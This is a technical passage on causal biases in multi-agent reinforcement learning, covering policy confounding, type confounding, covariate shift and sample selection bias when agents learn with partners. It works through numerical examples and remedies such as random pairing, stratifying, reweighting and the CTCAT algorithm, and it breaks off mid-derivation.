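An agent's habits can also create false correlations when the task and the partners stay the same. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their Frozen T-Maze test environment, an agent with memory sees a green or purple signal only at the start and must walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. A trained agent tends to take one path after green and another after purple. Its location then indicates the correct goal, so its network can stop using the remembered signal. This fails if something pushes the agent onto the other path.

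Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze, with ten runs per method, and tested them in a version where ice made them slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's episodes, at first improved on the ice and then got worse as they settled into fixed paths. Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a replay buffer, still did well on the ice long after they had found the best policy if the buffer held 100,000 experiences. When it held only 10,000, it soon contained almost nothing but recent behaviour, and performance on the ice fell. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but random actions were not enough in another environment, Key2Door.

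The formal definition applies the do-operator to the agent's summary of its situation. Let Φ(s) be the part of state s that the agent's network uses. The policy π confounds this summary if, for some state and action a, the expected reward R satisfies:

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

The left side covers only the situations that the policy leads to, while the right side covers every situation that fits the summary. An equivalent inequality for the next state also counts as policy confounding.

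*Breaking Habits*, a follow-up by Suau (2025), calculates how strong such a correlation becomes in a version of Key2Door. The agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other end. Location 6 is next to the door. There, moving right earns a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The calculation covers policies that choose the best action with different probabilities:

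| Probability of the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random usually has the key by the time it reaches location 6. A good agent almost always has it, so it could learn to go right without checking for the key. An agent with this habit fails if it starts an episode at location 6 with no key.

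The advantage in the last two columns is the value of an action minus the average value of being at that location. Many training methods use it to reduce noise, and Suau shows that it also works against the habit. As the agent improves, it learns almost nothing from the common action, moving right with the key, but a lot from the rare, informative mistake. In three small environments, PPO agents that learned from advantages handled unusual starting points and detours well, while agents that learned from raw action values did not. The benefit disappeared when advantages were rescaled within each batch, as most versions of PPO do, which may explain the poor PPO results in the earlier paper. Suau draws no conclusion about complex tasks and does not claim that advantages guarantee a causal summary.

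Policy confounding and type confounding have a similar structure. Location 6 groups together situations with and without the key, much as "cat" groups together kittens and adults. But either problem can occur without the other. An agent that acts on its location alone tries moving left and moving right at location 6 in the same mix of situations. It therefore compares the two actions correctly for the situations it normally meets, although its habit will fail in others. Alice's shop has only type confounding, because her habits affect which cats she tries each behaviour on but not which cats arrive.

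A large buffer with data from many stages protects against policy confounding because it contains a wider range of situations. However, it can cause type confounding if the partner mix changed between those stages.

### Schedules that react to the agent

Several current methods choose training partners according to how the agent is doing. Their published descriptions are detailed enough to apply the four questions, but the answers here are inferred from those descriptions, not measured.

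Maximum Entropy Population-based Training, or MEP, trains a varied population of partners and then samples the difficult ones more often. Teiletche and colleagues use the same sampling rule in PopGen, where a language model describes different styles of play and writes a programme for each. The rule ranks the K partners by the agent's recent average return with them, from 1 for the easiest to K for the hardest. The probability of drawing partner k is:

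p(k) = rank(k)^β / Σ_j rank(j)^β

With four partners and β = 1, the values PopGen uses, the partners receive 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the episodes.

PopGen draws the partner before the episode starts, regardless of what the agent is about to do, so at any point in training all behaviours face the same mix of partners. It also trains the agent with PPO, which learns from recent data, and a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the interaction. The partner mix should therefore hardly differ between the behaviours that the learner compares. The agent does train on a harder mix than the population as a whole, but this is covariate shift rather than type confounding.

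The answer could change if someone pooled the logs of a whole training run and averaged them by type, but the mix would vary only if partners changed places in the ranking. Kittens are harder to please than adults under both of Alice's behaviours, so with two partners and β = 1 this rule would give kittens two thirds of the stays throughout. If two partners swapped places, each one's share would move between one third and two thirds. If the agent switched behaviours at the same moment, each partner's share would differ by 33 points between the two behaviours. A difference of 25 points is enough to reverse the ranking of behaviours in Alice's example.

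*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and builds new partners to expose the agent's weaknesses. Training alternates between two phases. In one, the system trains a new partner to maximise the agent's regret, the gap between the return the best possible agent would get with that partner and what the current agent gets. The objective also rewards the partner for being able to cooperate well with some agent, since otherwise it could raise the regret by sabotaging the task. In the other phase, the agent trains with partners drawn uniformly from all those built so far. Wang, Nativi and colleagues decided against sampling the worst cases more often, because training might then concentrate on partners whose conventions conflict so badly that the agent cannot improve.

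The partners in ROTATE depend on the agent's earlier behaviour, but within one round of training the uniform draw gives every behaviour the same partner mix. The agent acts on its full history of states and actions and learns with PPO, so the learner's comparisons should be largely free of type confounding. This conclusion too depends on not pooling the rounds. With four rounds of equal length, the partner from the first round would account for 52% of all episodes and the partner from the fourth for only 6%. A behaviour that the agent gave up after the first round would have been tried with only one of the four partners, so its average could look excellent or terrible depending on how easy that partner was.

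### Data from other agents and players

Learning from someone else's records is riskier, because the learner may not have the information that the other agent acted on. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a self-driving car that learns from drone footage of human drivers, who reacted to brake lights that the footage does not show. They regard records of Go games as safe, since both players see the entire board. With partners, however, a view of the entire board can still omit relevant information, because it does not show what one player knows about the other's habits.

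The data set in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, October 2026) records separate agents learning a version of Overcooked, each with one fixed partner, from random play to expert play. The early, random part covers many behaviours with every partner. Towards the end, each partner mostly meets the behaviour that suits it, so the partner mix differs between behaviours. A learner that averaged the returns for each type of behaviour would therefore be exposed to type confounding. The sequence models that Jing and colleagues tested predict actions instead of averaging returns, so type confounding is unlikely to be the reason they often did worse than random play.

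CooT, a system that adapts to new partners without retraining, uses training data that tie each behaviour to a single partner. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026, *CooT*) first give each training partner a hidden preference, such as a liking for certain events in the kitchen. They train each partner jointly with an agent that learns the best response to it, select a varied set of these pairs, and record each pair playing together. No best response plays with another pair's partner. In a table of behaviour by partner, every row would have 100% in one cell and zero in the others, so there is no overlap. If one pair scored 200 points and another 100, we could not tell from the records whether the difference came from the partners or from the behaviours.

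This does not cause type confounding in CooT, because CooT never compares average returns. It reads records of a partner's earlier play and learns to predict the action that the partner's best response would take. But it may have a different weakness. During training, the records also contain the best response's actions, which identify the partner just as well as the partner's own actions do. CooT could learn to rely on them, much as the maze agent relied on its location. They are missing when it meets a new partner, because it then has only records of its own play. In Overcooked and a football game, CooT still adapted better than the methods it was compared with, so any such reliance did not prevent adaptation.

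The problem is easiest to see in records of human play. Jing and colleagues mention a curated collection of more than 3,000 high-quality games of Hanabi, used to train stand-ins for human players. People who play cards online often choose their partners, and strong players tend to choose each other. If the players in a set of logs paired up this way, the mix of partners almost certainly differs between behaviours, because experienced players also use more elaborate hint conventions.

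Suppose that, without a certain convention, games with expert partners average 22 points out of 25 and games with novices average 16, and that using the convention lowers the score by one point with either group. Players use it in 80% of games with experts and 20% of games with novices, and the two groups are equally common. Games with the convention then average 19.8 points and games without it average 17.2, so the convention appears to raise the score by 2.6 points even though it lowers the score with both groups. Keeping every card and hint in the history would not be enough to remove this bias, because players may have chosen the convention based on a partner's rating or earlier games together, and a record of the moves contains neither. Selecting only high-quality games would add a separate selection problem.

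## Telling it from covariate shift and sample selection bias

An archive of Hanabi games can mislead a learner in several ways. Type confounding occurs if strong players used a convention mostly with other strong players. Covariate shift occurs if the archive holds a larger share of strong players than the agent will meet after training. Sample selection bias occurs if the curators removed low-scoring games, which makes a convention that often leads to very low scores look safer than it is.

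The three problems differ in where the mismatch lies:

- Under type confounding, the partner mix differs between behaviours within the training data, so p(n | π, θ) varies with π.
- Under covariate shift, all behaviours share one partner mix in training but deployment has another, so p_train(n | θ) ≠ p_deploy(n | θ).
- Under sample selection bias, the chance that a record stays in the data depends on things related to both the behaviour and the outcome. If k = 1 marks a record that stays, the learner sees p(y | π, k = 1) when it needs p(y | π).

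Epidemiologists make a related distinction between internal and external validity. *Simple Graphical Rules for Assessing Selection Bias* (Lu and colleagues) defines an estimate as internally valid if it equals the true effect in the people studied, and externally valid if that true effect equals the one in the target population. Confounding damages internal validity, covariate shift damages external validity, and selection can damage either.

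### A different mix at deployment

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function*, studied data in which the inputs to a prediction, called covariates, are distributed differently than in the whole population, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A ban on smoking in public may change how many people smoke heavily but does not change the risk for a person with given habits.

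For an agent that works with partners, the relevant covariate is the partner. Suppose a type contains two kinds of partner, A and B, and the agent chooses its behaviour at random throughout training:

| | With A | With B | Training (70% A) | Deployment (30% A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour 1 | 90% | 20% | 69% | 41% |
| Behaviour 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 69% is correct for the training mix but wrong for deployment, where behaviour 2 is better. The ranking changes when the share of A falls below 3/7, or about 43%.

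Shimodaira's remedy weights each training record by the density of its covariate in the population divided by that covariate's density in the data. Here, records with A get a weight of 0.3/0.7 and records with B get 0.7/0.3. If the agent used behaviour 1 a thousand times, its 630 successes with A then count as 270 and its 60 successes with B count as 140, which gives an estimated success rate of 41%. The estimate becomes noisier because it depends heavily on only 300 records with B.

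Shimodaira also proved that, with enough data, the weights are unnecessary if the model can represent the true relation. A learner that keeps a separate value for each partner can represent it, but one that keeps a single value per type cannot, because one number cannot equal both 90% and 20%. Keeping one value per type makes type-based learning practical but also exposes it to covariate shift.

Even so, covariate shift alone cannot reverse a ranking that holds for every partner. Both behaviours still face the same mix of partners, so the better one's overall lead is a weighted average of its leads with each partner, as it is for causal values. A new mix changes the weights, but the average stays between the smallest and largest of these leads, so it remains positive. Confounding can reverse such a ranking, as it did in Alice's records, because it gives the two behaviours different mixes.

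The ranking in the A and B example could flip only because the two kinds of partner have different best responses, behaviour 1 for A and behaviour 2 for B. If all partners within a type share a best response, a change in their mix cannot make the agent's choice wrong. This guarantee covers only partners for whom the ranking is known to hold, so it does not extend to a new kind of partner who first appears at deployment.

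### Curricula that change the mix

A training curriculum, which adjusts the environments to the agent's current abilities, can itself create covariate shift. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. Their example is a self-driving car that must cope with ice, which is rare and hard to see in advance. A curriculum that favours difficult conditions may include a lot of ice. The car could then overestimate the chance of ice and drive too slowly in fair weather.

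The shift matters only when the car cannot tell which conditions it is in. Let z be the hidden condition and h the history of what the agent has seen and done. The value of a policy after that history is:

V(π | h) = Σ_z P(z | h) · V(π | h, z), with P(z | h) ∝ P(z) · P(h | z)

The curriculum changes only P(z), how common each condition is. If the history identifies the condition, P(z | h) is 1 for that condition under either distribution, and the value stays the same, provided that every condition found at deployment also occurs in training. If the history leaves z uncertain, the change in P(z) also changes the agent's expectations and may change the best policy.

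The same calculation applies to partners A and B. Suppose that 90% of A partners and 10% of B partners make a certain opening move, and that the success rates for the rest of the game are as before. After seeing the move, the agent should put the chance of A at 95% under the training mix and 79% under the deployment mix. Behaviour 1 is better whenever this chance is above 43%, so the agent should choose it under either mix. If instead 60% of A partners and 40% of B partners make the move, the chances become 78% and 39%, and the best choice under the deployment mix is behaviour 2. The change of mix can therefore do harm only if the agent is still uncertain about its partner's type after the move, though such uncertainty doesn't always lead to harm.

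In one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is rewarded in each episode, and the agent cannot see which. The apple is rewarded in 70% of episodes and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is rewarded in the other 30% and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana therefore averages 3.0, and always choosing the apple averages 2.1. The apple becomes the better choice once it is rewarded in more than 77% of episodes. When a curriculum chose both the rooms and the rewarded fruit, the apple's share repeatedly moved above and below this threshold, and the agents did not learn to choose the banana consistently.

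A simple remedy, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, is to let the curriculum choose everything except the hidden condition and to draw that at its real rate. This worked well in the fruit task. On the road, however, it gives the car little practice on ice. Their own method, SAMPLR, keeps the extra practice but changes what the agent learns from it:

1. The curriculum picks a track, perhaps an icy one, and the car drives along it.
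2. At each step, a belief model estimates how much ice lies ahead from the real-world rate and the ice the car has already met.
3. A second simulator copies the car's physical state, lays new ice on the unvisited road according to that estimate, and carries out the car's action.
4. The agent learns from the resulting "fictitious transition", meaning the next state and reward in the second simulator.

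In the driving experiment, the prior for the share of icy tiles was a Beta(1, 15) distribution, with a mean of about 6%. After ten icy and ten dry tiles, the estimate for the road ahead would rise to 11/36, or about 31%. The car can therefore drive on unusually icy roads while learning the value of its actions under realistic odds of ice.

Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and tested them on Formula 1 tracks. PLR, or Prioritized Level Replay, is the curriculum that SAMPLR extends, and it replays the environments with the highest estimated regret. The average scores were:

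| Ice on the test track | Random tracks at the real ice rate | PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding under realistic conditions and did much better on very icy roads. Contrary to the introductory story, plain PLR showed its agents less ice than random sampling did, probably because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and the regret estimates grow with returns. The results therefore support correcting a curriculum's mix of tracks, but they are no evidence that curricula make drivers too cautious. SAMPLR had an exact belief model and a perfect second simulator, so a version that had to learn either one would probably gain less.

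Jiang and colleagues adapted the method from Off-Belief Learning, which trains cooperative agents on fictitious transitions that assume the other players' past actions followed a fixed base policy. This stops the agents from developing private codes that new partners would not understand. A simulator could correct a partner mix in the same way by pausing the game at each learning step and substituting a partner drawn from the deployment mix, conditional on the history so far. The designer would need to know that mix and be able to start a partner in the middle of a game.

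### Records that never reach the learner

Sample selection bias can occur even when the pairing is perfectly random. Suppose Alice tosses a coin to choose the behaviour for each cat, and each behaviour gets 500 kittens and 500 adults. Behaviour 1 succeeds in 500 stays and behaviour 2 in 600. However, 80% of the failures under behaviour 1 never get into her records, perhaps because those customers leave without filling in the feedback form. She then has:

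| | Behaviour 1, all stays | Behaviour 1, logged stays | Behaviour 2, all logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kittens | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 220 (68%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Adult cats | 350 of 500 (70%) | 350 of 380 (92%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| All cats | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 600 (83%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

Splitting the records by age does not help, because behaviour 1 now looks better with both kittens and adults. The missing failures make the success rates within each age group wrong, whereas type confounding leaves those rates right and makes only their weights wrong. The missing failures also change the apparent partner mix. Kittens make up 37% of the logged stays under behaviour 1 and 50% under behaviour 2, so an analyst who checked only the logged mix could mistake the problem for confounding.

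A training system could lose records in the same way if it saved only completed episodes and most failures under behaviour 1 ended in a time-out. Storkey warns that data cleaning can also have this effect. For example, discarding illegible handwriting may remove some letters more often than others.

The size of the distortion follows from the odds of success, which are successes divided by failures:

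logged odds = true odds × (share of successes logged / share of failures logged)

For behaviour 1 this gives 1 × (1 / 0.2) = 5, or five successes for every failure. The ranking flips once more than a third of behaviour 1's failures are missing. If both behaviours lost 80% of their failures, the measured success rates would be 83% for behaviour 1 and 88% for behaviour 2. The ranking would be right, but both rates would be too high and behaviour 2's lead would be half its true size.

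Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, trace the many forms of selection bias in epidemiology to one causal structure, in which the analysis conditions on a common effect of two variables. One is the treatment or a cause of it, and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. In the shop, both the behaviour and the outcome affect whether Alice logs a stay, so "logged" is a collider, and she conditions on it by looking only at logged stays.

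Selection bias can arise even when the outcome does not directly affect which records are kept. Hernán and colleagues describe a trial of an HIV drug in which patients drop out because of side effects or because their immune systems are badly damaged. Treated patients who stay despite the side effects are less likely to have severe immune damage, so among those who remain, the drug will seem to prevent AIDS even if it does not. A demanding behaviour could look good for the same reason if it drove unskilled players out of the game. Random assignment does not prevent this bias, because people drop out after they are assigned.

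The best remedy is to log every episode from its start. If that isn't possible, the analyst can weight each retained record by the inverse of its chance of being retained. Hernán and colleagues give the example of four similar untreated women, three of whom leave the study, so the one who remains counts four times. Likewise, if each of Alice's 100 logged failures under behaviour 1 counts five times, she recovers the true 500. But she must know the loss rate for failures, and weights calculated from the cat's age and the behaviour alone would not be enough. In the HIV trial, the weights work only if the patients who stayed are representative of those who left with the same recorded characteristics, which the data cannot confirm.

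Economists often model the selection process. Storkey credits James Heckman with the first such solution, from 1974. Heckman's model assumes that the outcome and the chance of selection both depend linearly on the covariates, and that the random errors in the two relations are jointly Gaussian. The correlation between the errors captures the link between selection and outcome. If the errors are independent, the bias disappears and only covariate shift remains.

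### Does covariate shift lead to selection bias?

Xing and colleagues also separate type confounding from covariate shift in a footnote. They write that covariate shift comes from different training and test distributions, "leading to sample selection bias", while type confounding leads to confounding bias. They are right that the problems differ, but under the standard statistical definitions the claim about selection bias is backwards. In the A and B example, every record reached the learner and the success rates with each partner were correct, so the shift did not lead to any selection by outcome.

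Selection can lead to covariate shift, though. If a faulty logger lost half of all records with B, regardless of behaviour and outcome, the only fault in the data would be too large a share of records with A. According to Storkey, selection counts as sample selection bias only if it depends on the outcome, and otherwise reduces to simple covariate shift.

The footnote is easier to defend as a description of how machine learning researchers use the term. Huang, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, write that differing training and test distributions are "commonly referred to as sample selection bias", and Jiang and colleagues describe curriculum-induced shift as one form of it. The term also has a broad use in epidemiology, where *Roadmap for Systematic Identification and Analysis of Multiple Biases in Causal Inference* (2026) applies "selection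 bias" to any case in which the analysis sample does not represent the target population. *Causal Inference and Effect Estimation Using Observational Data* contrasts this traditional meaning with the narrower causal one, in which the bias comes from a collider.

Type confounding can also be called "selection bias". Hernán and colleagues note that statisticians and econometricians sometimes use that term for what epidemiologists call confounding by indication, where a patient's condition influences the choice of treatment. Alice's original habit of choosing a routine based on how the cat looked fits that description.

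The causal literature separates these problems because they have different graphs. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* explains the convention of adding a selection node, S, to a causal graph. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable differs between populations, and an arrow from a variable to S means that it affects which cases enter the data. For partners, covariate shift is S → n, and the selection in Alice's log is π → S ← y. The arrow out of S opens no path between behaviour and outcome, so a comparison made with one partner in training still holds for that partner at deployment. The arrows into S make it a collider, which biases even that comparison.

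One case falls between covariate shift and sample selection bias. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* (2026) points out that selection can bias an average effect without any collider, if it changes the distribution of a variable that the size of the effect depends on. The logger that lost half the records with B would cause this bias, because the advantage of behaviour 1 over behaviour 2 depends on the partner. Although the bias comes from selection, Shimodaira's weights would correct it as they correct any other covariate shift.

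### The same table from two different causes

A learner's replay buffer may also delete records selectively. Suppose Alice tosses a coin for 3,000 stays, so that each behaviour gets 750 kittens and 750 adults, and then stores only part of the results:

| | Successes in all stays | Share kept | Successes in kept stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour 1, kittens | 225 of 750 | One third | 75 of 250 |
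| Behaviour 1, adult cats | 525 of 750 | All | 525 of 750 |
| Behaviour 2, kittens | 300 of 750 | All | 300 of 750 |
| Behaviour 2, adult cats | 600 of 750 | One third | 200 of 250 |

The kept stays reproduce the table from her original, confounded records, with 60% success for behaviour 1 and 50% for behaviour 2. This time, though, age did not influence which behaviour she used. Age and behaviour both affected which records were kept, so the link between them comes from selecting on a collider and not from a common cause. Nobody could tell from the kept records alone which history produced them.

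This may not matter for the analysis. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of exercise and heart disease restricted to firefighters. Parents' social status affects both heart disease and the chance of becoming a firefighter, and people who like physical activity are also more likely to become one. Social status is not a common cause of exercise and heart disease, but the investigators still have to compare people of similar status. Similarly, comparing cats of the same age corrects both versions of Alice's table, because the deletions depended on age and behaviour but not on the outcome within those groups.

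The cause does matter for preventing the problem. Random pairing would have fixed Alice's original records, but it cannot fix a buffer that deletes records after the pairing. She would have to change the deletion rule or keep a running count of what it removed. To find out which problem she has, she can count the stays as they begin. If the behaviours had the same mix of partners then but different mixes in the buffer, the buffer created the link between behaviour and partner type.

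A rule that ranks stored episodes by their return or prediction error is riskier, since it can select by outcome and distort the success rates with each partner. The PLR buffer mostly avoids this because it stores tracks rather than episodes. It ranks tracks by the agent's past results, so a lucky or unlucky result can change how often a track comes up, but the agent drives the track again each time and learns from the new outcome.

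### When the problems occur together

Fixing one problem may leave the agent with the wrong choice if another is also present. Return to partners A and B, and suppose training has equal numbers of each. The agent uses behaviour 1 with 80% of A partners and 20% of B partners, and deployment has 30% A. The estimated value of behaviour 1 depends on which corrections the analyst makes:

| Correction | Value of behaviour 1 | Value of behaviour 2 |
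|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 50% |
| Confounding only | 55% | 50% |
| Covariate shift only | 64% | 50% |
| Both | 41% | 50% |

Only the last row gives the right choice. The analyst can make both corrections at once by calculating the success rate with each partner and weighting it by that partner's share at deployment. If some failures are also missing from the data, the analyst must correct for that first, because the success rates with each partner would otherwise be wrong.

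Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, argue that such combinations are common. For example, past prices may reflect market conditions that nobody recorded, and data from different regions may follow different rules. The paper also allows for the same action to have a different effect at deployment, which is a more serious change than covariate shift. This would happen if a human partner had become much better at the game since training. Shimodaira's weights do not correct for this change, because they work only if the success rate with each partner stays the same.

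Correcting for confounding can also introduce selection bias. Hernán and colleagues describe HIV treatment in which doctors choose a later dose after checking a patient's blood count. The count confounds the effect of the later dose, but it was itself affected by the earlier dose and the patient's underlying immune damage. Comparing only patients with equal counts therefore removes the confounding of the later dose but creates selection bias for the earlier one. The same problem could arise if an agent changes its behaviour halfway through a task according to how much its partner trusts it, because trust depends on both the agent's earlier behaviour and the partner's temperament. Weighting by the chance of each successive choice avoids the problem if the data includes everything that influenced those choices.

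The table below compares the three problems when the success rate with each partner stays the same at deployment.

| | Type confounding | Covariate shift | Sample selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The partner influences both the behaviour used and the outcome | Deployment has a different partner mix from training | Behaviour and outcome, or their causes, affect which records survive |
| Diagnostic sign | Partner mixes differ between behaviours when episodes begin | Mixes match between behaviours but differ from deployment | Missing episodes are more common for some combinations of behaviour and partner or outcome |
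| Remedy | Pair at random, or compare within each partner and use one mix for all behaviours | Weight partners by their shares at deployment | Log every episode, or weight records by the inverse of their chance of survival |
| More data of the same kind | Narrows the interval around a biased value | Narrows the interval around the right value for the training mix | Narrows the interval around the value for surviving records |

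## Removing the bias by random pairing, stratifying or reweighting

An agent that is still collecting data can avoid type confounding by choosing its behaviours at random, so that they are paired randomly with partners. If the data already exist, an analyst can correct for the confounding by stratifying, which compares the behaviours separately for each partner instance, or by reweighting, which counts some records more than others. Random pairing is preferable where possible, because it works even if nobody knows how the partners differ.

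### Random pairing

In random pairing, chance decides which behaviour the agent uses with each partner. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) compares potential outcomes to genes to explain why this removes confounding. When a cat arrives at Alice's shop, its potential outcomes are already fixed: whether its owner would be pleased after behaviour 1, and whether its owner would be pleased after behaviour 2. A coin toss cannot depend on either outcome, just as it cannot depend on the cat's genes, so the cats that get each behaviour are a random sample of all her cats. In the notation of the two theorems, p(n | π, θ) equals p(n | θ) for every behaviour, so the naive value equals the causal value. The samples also match on temperament, diet and anything else Alice did not record.

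The match holds only on average. With 40 stays per behaviour, the gap between the two shares of kittens has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Alice can remove this gap by using each behaviour with two of every four kittens, in random order, and doing the same for adults. With m stays per behaviour, this lowers the standard error of her comparison from 0.70/√m to 0.64/√m, about as much as 20% more stays would.

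With simulated partners, an agent can try every behaviour with the same partner. According to *Causal Inference*, such a crossover design is valid only if one trial does not affect the next and the effect of a behaviour does not change over time. A simulated partner that resets between episodes meets both conditions, but a person who learns from each game does not.

The agent should log the partner's identity and the probability with which it chose the behaviour. An analyst can then break the results down by partner and correct for unequal probabilities. This lets the agent use a biased coin, or different coins for different partners. For example, it can choose the behaviour it currently prefers 80% of the time. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, call this kind of record "perfect logging".

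The main drawback of choosing at random is that some partners get a worse behaviour. If Alice tosses a coin for 800 stays, about 400 cats get behaviour 1, and she can expect 40 fewer satisfied customers than if she had used behaviour 2 throughout. She does no worse than with her old habit, which also satisfied 55% of customers. Random assignment can do much more harm in other settings, and *Causal Inference* says an ethics committee would probably not approve a trial that gave out donor hearts at random.

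The human-data study in *JaxAHT* paired people with bots at random. The researchers paid 180 people to play a game in which a person and a bot gather food on a grid. The bot's strategy is the behaviour, and the person is the partner. Each person played ten games with a bot "uniformly sampled from a set of bots". The first two games were practice, which left 1,440 recorded games across all players. Skilled players were equally likely to get any of the bots, so the bots' average scores are comparable even though nobody measured skill.

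It is unclear from the description whether the bot was drawn once per person or before every game. If it was drawn once per person, the eight games are not independent, and with up to 13 bots there would be only about 14 people per bot. If it was drawn before every game, an analyst could compare bots within the same person, but habits learned with one bot might carry over to the next.

The researchers then removed people who seemed not to be playing in good faith, which left 1,299 games. One criterion was a score of zero in at least five of the eight games. This criterion depends on the outcome, and so possibly on the bot. One of the bots does not approach a piece of food until the human is next to it. People who never worked this out would tend to score zero and be removed from the data, which would make the bot look easier to work with than it is. The rule may be reasonable for the study's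 purpose, which was to build human-like partners, but a comparison of bots should use all 1,440 games.

### Stratifying

Stratifying follows Theorem 4.1 directly:

1. Sort the records by partner instance and behaviour.
2. Calculate the average outcome in each cell of the resulting table.
3. For each behaviour, average its cells, weighting every instance by its share of the population.

Epidemiologists call this standardisation. *Causal Inference* illustrates it with 20 heart patients, of whom 12 are in a critical condition. Nine of the critical patients and four of the other eight receive a transplant. Of the 13 patients with a transplant, 7 die (54%), against 3 of the 7 without one (43%), so transplants appear harmful. But with or without a transplant, two thirds of the critical patients and a quarter of the others die. Weighting these rates by the sizes of the two groups, 12 and 8, gives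 a death rate of 50% either way.

Stratifying lets the analyst see every cell, so empty cells are easy to notice. If one behaviour is best in every row, the data support the assumption that the type has a shared best response. If the best behaviour differs between rows, the agent probably needs finer types.

The method becomes difficult with many partners. A table for 10,000 partners and four behaviours has 40,000 cells, most of which may contain few records or none. The analyst can group similar partners, for example by skill, but differences within a group can still cause confounding.

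### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps the records together and changes how much each one counts. Xing and colleagues start from the naive value in Theorem 4.2 and multiply each term by a weight w:

Σ_n p(y | π, n) · p(n | π, θ) · w(π, n, θ)

The sum equals the causal value if the weight replaces the partner mix under the behaviour with the population mix:

w(π, n, θ) = p(n | θ) / p(n | π, θ)

By Bayes' rule, the denominator equals p(n | θ) · p(π | n, θ) / p(π | θ). The population mix then cancels, which leaves:

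w(π, n, θ) = p(π | θ) / p(π | n, θ)

Each record's weight is the overall share of the behaviour divided by its propensity with that partner. The formula in Theorem 4.3 is the sum above with this weight. A record counts for more than one if the agent used the behaviour less often with that partner than it did overall, and for less than one if it used the behaviour more often.

Alice used each behaviour in half of all stays. Behaviour 1 has a propensity of 0.25 with kittens and 0.75 with adults, so its weight is 0.5/0.25 = 2 with kittens and 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 with adults.

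| | Stays | Successes | Weight | Weighted stays | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour 1, kittens | 250 | 75 | 2 | 500 | 150 |
| Behaviour 1, adult cats | 750 | 525 | 2/3 | 500 | 350 |
| Behaviour 2, kittens | 750 | 300 | 2/3 | 500 | 200 |
| Behaviour 2, adult cats | 250 | 200 | 2 | 500 | 400 |

Behaviour 1 now has 500 successes in 1,000 weighted stays, and behaviour 2 has 600. The estimate for behaviour 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the estimate for behaviour 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so both now match the causal values.

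### The CTCAT algorithm

CTCAT applies these weights while the agent learns. Xing and colleagues write it for Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate, or Q-value, of how good each choice is. The input is a stream of records from one type, each with a partner instance, a behaviour and an outcome. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set up two sets of counters. C(π | θ) counts how often the agent has used each behaviour with the type, and C(π | θ, n) counts how often it has used each behaviour with each instance.
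2. Take the next record and add one to the matching counter in each set.
3. Divide the counts by their totals to estimate p(π | θ) and p(π | θ, n).
4. Calculate the corrected reward, r̂ = r · p(π | θ) / p(π | θ, n).
5. Use r̂ in place of r to update the Q-value.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the Q-values converge.

For a single choice with a single outcome, the usual update is Q(π) ← Q(π) + α(r̂ − Q(π)), where r̂ is the corrected reward and the learning rate α sets how far each record moves the estimate. Under behaviour 1, with the final weights, the corrected reward is 2 for a satisfied kitten owner, 2/3 for a satisfied owner of an adult cat, and 0 for a dissatisfied owner. Individual corrected rewards can therefore exceed the highest real reward, but their average over the 1,000 stays is 0.5.

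The counters cover the agent's whole history, whereas a fixed learning rate gives most influence to recent records, so the weights can be wrong if the agent's habits change. Suppose Alice tosses a coin for 2,000 stays and then follows her old habit for another 2,000. By the end, the counters put behaviour 1's propensity at 0.375 with kittens and 0.625 with adults, so its weights are 4/3 and 0.8 when they should be 2 and 2/3. If the Q-values reflect only the recent stays, the correction is too weak, and behaviour 1 still looks slightly better, scoring 0.52 to behaviour 2's 0.51. To avoid this, the counts should cover the same records that the Q-values reflect.

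### Whether the population mix is inaccessible

An analyst can find the population mix, p(n | θ), by counting the partner identities that CTCAT already needs. The algorithm keeps the necessary counts, since summing C(π | θ, n) over all behaviours gives the number of records with instance n. Xing and colleagues, however, regard the mix as inaccessible and so present the cancellation of p(n | θ) as the key step.

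With weights from the final counts, stratifying and reweighting give exactly the same answer. Let N be the number of records, N_n the number with instance n, N_π the number with behaviour π, and N_πn the number with both. If S_πn is the total reward in that last group, the reweighted average is:

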